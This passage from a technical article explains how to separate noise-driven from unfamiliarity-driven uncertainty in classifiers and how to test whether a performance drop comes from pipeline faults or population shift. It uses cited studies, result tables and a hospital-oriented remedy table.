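Some of this correlation comes from how the two parts are calculated. Suppose two models estimate error probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 for one case, and 0.1 and 0.3 for another. The estimates differ by a factor of three in both cases, but the aleatoric part rises from 0.14 bits in the first case to 0.68 in the second, and the epistemic part rises from 0.004 to 0.047. When most error probabilities are low, both parts mostly rise and fall with p. The Risk Advisor papers don't report how strongly Risk Advisor's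 two parts correlate.

*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) offers a partial defence by pointing out that if noisy cases also tend to be unfamiliar, two correct estimates must correlate. It therefore asks for more than a low correlation. Each estimate should follow its own kind of uncertainty, and should not follow the other kind where the true uncertainties are unrelated. Checking only the first condition is too easy a test, because a single measure of total uncertainty could pass as both estimates.

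Mucsányi and colleagues expected some correlation because ambiguous photographs are under-represented in ImageNet's training data, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also reduced the correlation to 0.15 by using two unrelated tools, the network's ordinary class probabilities and a distance between the new image's internal features and those of the training images. However, the distance tool had been trained on the kind of image damage used in the test, and it lost its advantage on stronger damage. Their results cover two image datasets and networks that had finished training on plenty of data, so results may differ when data are scarce.

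Work from 2026 mostly keeps the distinction between noise and unfamiliarity but estimates the two differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, illustrates the distinction by estimating noise from class probabilities and unfamiliarity from the density of internal features. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) compares 19 method combinations on three datasets and finds that ensembles of separately trained networks perform best and mix the two least.

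*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) has the most useful result for a hospital. Its language model has a separate component that learns to estimate noise from disagreement among annotators. Without that component, the correlation between the noise estimate and human disagreement fell from 0.785 to 0.356, while the epistemic estimate hardly changed. Five varied ensemble members also did better than 15 identically configured ones, which is a reason to doubt an ensemble of ten models that differ only by seed. If the hospital wants to know which scans are ambiguous, it should ask several radiologists to read some of them.

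Researchers can now also check such methods against known answers. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) released 13 partly artificial versions of real datasets for which the true class probabilities are known. Testing the Risk Advisor's diagnoses on these datasets would be much more rigorous than relying on three plots.

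### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Corrupted inputs need another approach, because a fault and a real change can produce the same data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It might also fall because the step that joins two database tables failed and filled the listening column with zeros, while the subscribers' behaviour stayed the same.

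Methods that assume one explanation do badly when the other is true. Leest and colleagues compared reweighting with optimal transport. Reweighting assumes that the population changed, while optimal transport assumes that only the recorded values changed and matches new cases to labelled old ones. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score.

| What changed | Assume no drop | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
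|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both had changed, the two methods did worse than assuming that performance had stayed the same.

Counterfactual Model Testing recreates both changes on old cases with known labels:

1. Use pipeline records to find out what broke. These might show the share of failed joins, the age of a stored data snapshot or the software version that processed each case.
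2. Damage the labelled cases in the same way. If 60% of new cases have no recorded age, blank ages at random until 60% of the old cases have none, then fill the gaps as the live pipeline does.
3. Reweight the old cases to match the new population, using only columns that the fault didn't affect.
4. Run the classifier on the result and compare its answers with the known labels. This estimates current performance.
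5. Undo one fault, leave everything else in place and run the classifier again. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing that fault.

The population matters even when evaluating a repair, as an invented example shows. A bank's classifier is right for 95% of salaried and 85% of self-employed applicants. A failed join then removes half of the recorded incomes, which lowers these figures to 93% and 75%. Meanwhile, the share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 50%.

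| | Old mix of applicants | New mix of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All incomes present | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| Half the incomes missing | 89.4% | 84.0% |

Accuracy has fallen from 93% to 84%. Repairing the join would recover six points. The change in applicants caused the other three points of the drop. Tested on the old mix of applicants, the repair would appear to recover only 3.6 points.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 benchmark tasks from the TableShift collection and on three time-ordered datasets, including ones on subscriptions and loans. The population changes were real, but the researchers added the faults themselves. For faults that left values missing, the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, was as follows:

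| Method | TableShift | Subscriptions | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Reweighting on all columns | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
| Optimal transport | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Recreate the fault only | 2.69 | 12.32 | 5.60 |
| Recreate the fault and the population | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

Recreating both was usually best, but assuming no drop gave a smaller error for the F1 score on loan default (2.90 against 3.39). Estimates of the gain from a repair were more accurate in every reported comparison when the test also recreated the new population.

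The subscription data also served as a twelve-week case study, which showed that the size of a fault is a poor guide to which repair should come first. The study used five added faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, many joins to the user-profile table had failed, but repairing them would have helped little, while correcting a table of payment types would have helped most. In week 9, the best repair was fixing a currency conversion, although a test on the old population wrongly predicted that this would do slight harm. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision.

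The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The fall also occurred without the added faults, and it coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. Leest and colleagues don't know the cause. A concept shift could explain the fall, and rearranging old labelled cases can't reproduce such a shift.

All the experiments assume that engineers identify the faults correctly, and none of them tested what happens when engineers blame the wrong fault. When four faults occurred together and the test recreated only some of them, the estimates got worse but were still useful. The method also needs pipeline records, which a hospital may not have for its scanners, but it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals. If a software update has started compressing scans, the hospital can compress its stored, labelled scans in the same way and run them through the detector.

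### From a warning sign to a remedy

The hospital should check for pipeline faults first, because checking takes little effort and retraining on damaged data could build the fault into the next classifier. After that, the hospital learns more from a group of similar errors than from the scores of a single case.

Suppose the second-stage model flags 50 similar scans. Two radiologists read them independently and agree on 45, and the detector is wrong on 30 of those 45. Noise can't be the main explanation, because the scans contain enough information for people to agree. The hospital can try another model, such as one of the networks that Fang and colleagues trained, on the same 30 scans. If that model gets 25 right, a better detector would help. If it fails too, both models may lack training examples like these.

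If the radiologists had disagreed on most of the scans, a referral might not be enough, and the hospital might need a follow-up scan. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that extra measurements can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty.

| Observed sign | Check | Remedy if the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values, a sudden jump in one column, or trouble at one site only | Recreate the fault on stored labelled cases and measure the drop | Repair the fault with the largest estimated gain, and refer affected cases until then |
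| Errors on cases that resemble the training data, with no clear pattern | Have several experts label a sample independently and see whether they disagree | Refer such cases to a person, or collect another measurement |
| Inputs that a simple classifier can tell apart from the old ones | Label a random sample and see whether the error rate is high | Collect training data from the new group, or ask the supplier to, and refer these cases meanwhile |
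| The same mistake again and again, on cases where experts agree | See whether another kind of model, trained on ordinary labels, gets held-out cases of this kind right | Replace or retrain the classifier, or refer this group if that isn't possible |
| Classes more or less common than before | Label a random sample from each predicted class and see whether the cases within each true class look the same as before | Reweight for the new class frequencies, then recalibrate and reset the thresholds |
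| More errors in fresh labels, although the inputs look the same | Rule out a change in how people assign labels, then compare outcomes for similar old and new cases | Retrain on recent labels, and stop relying on the old risk scores |
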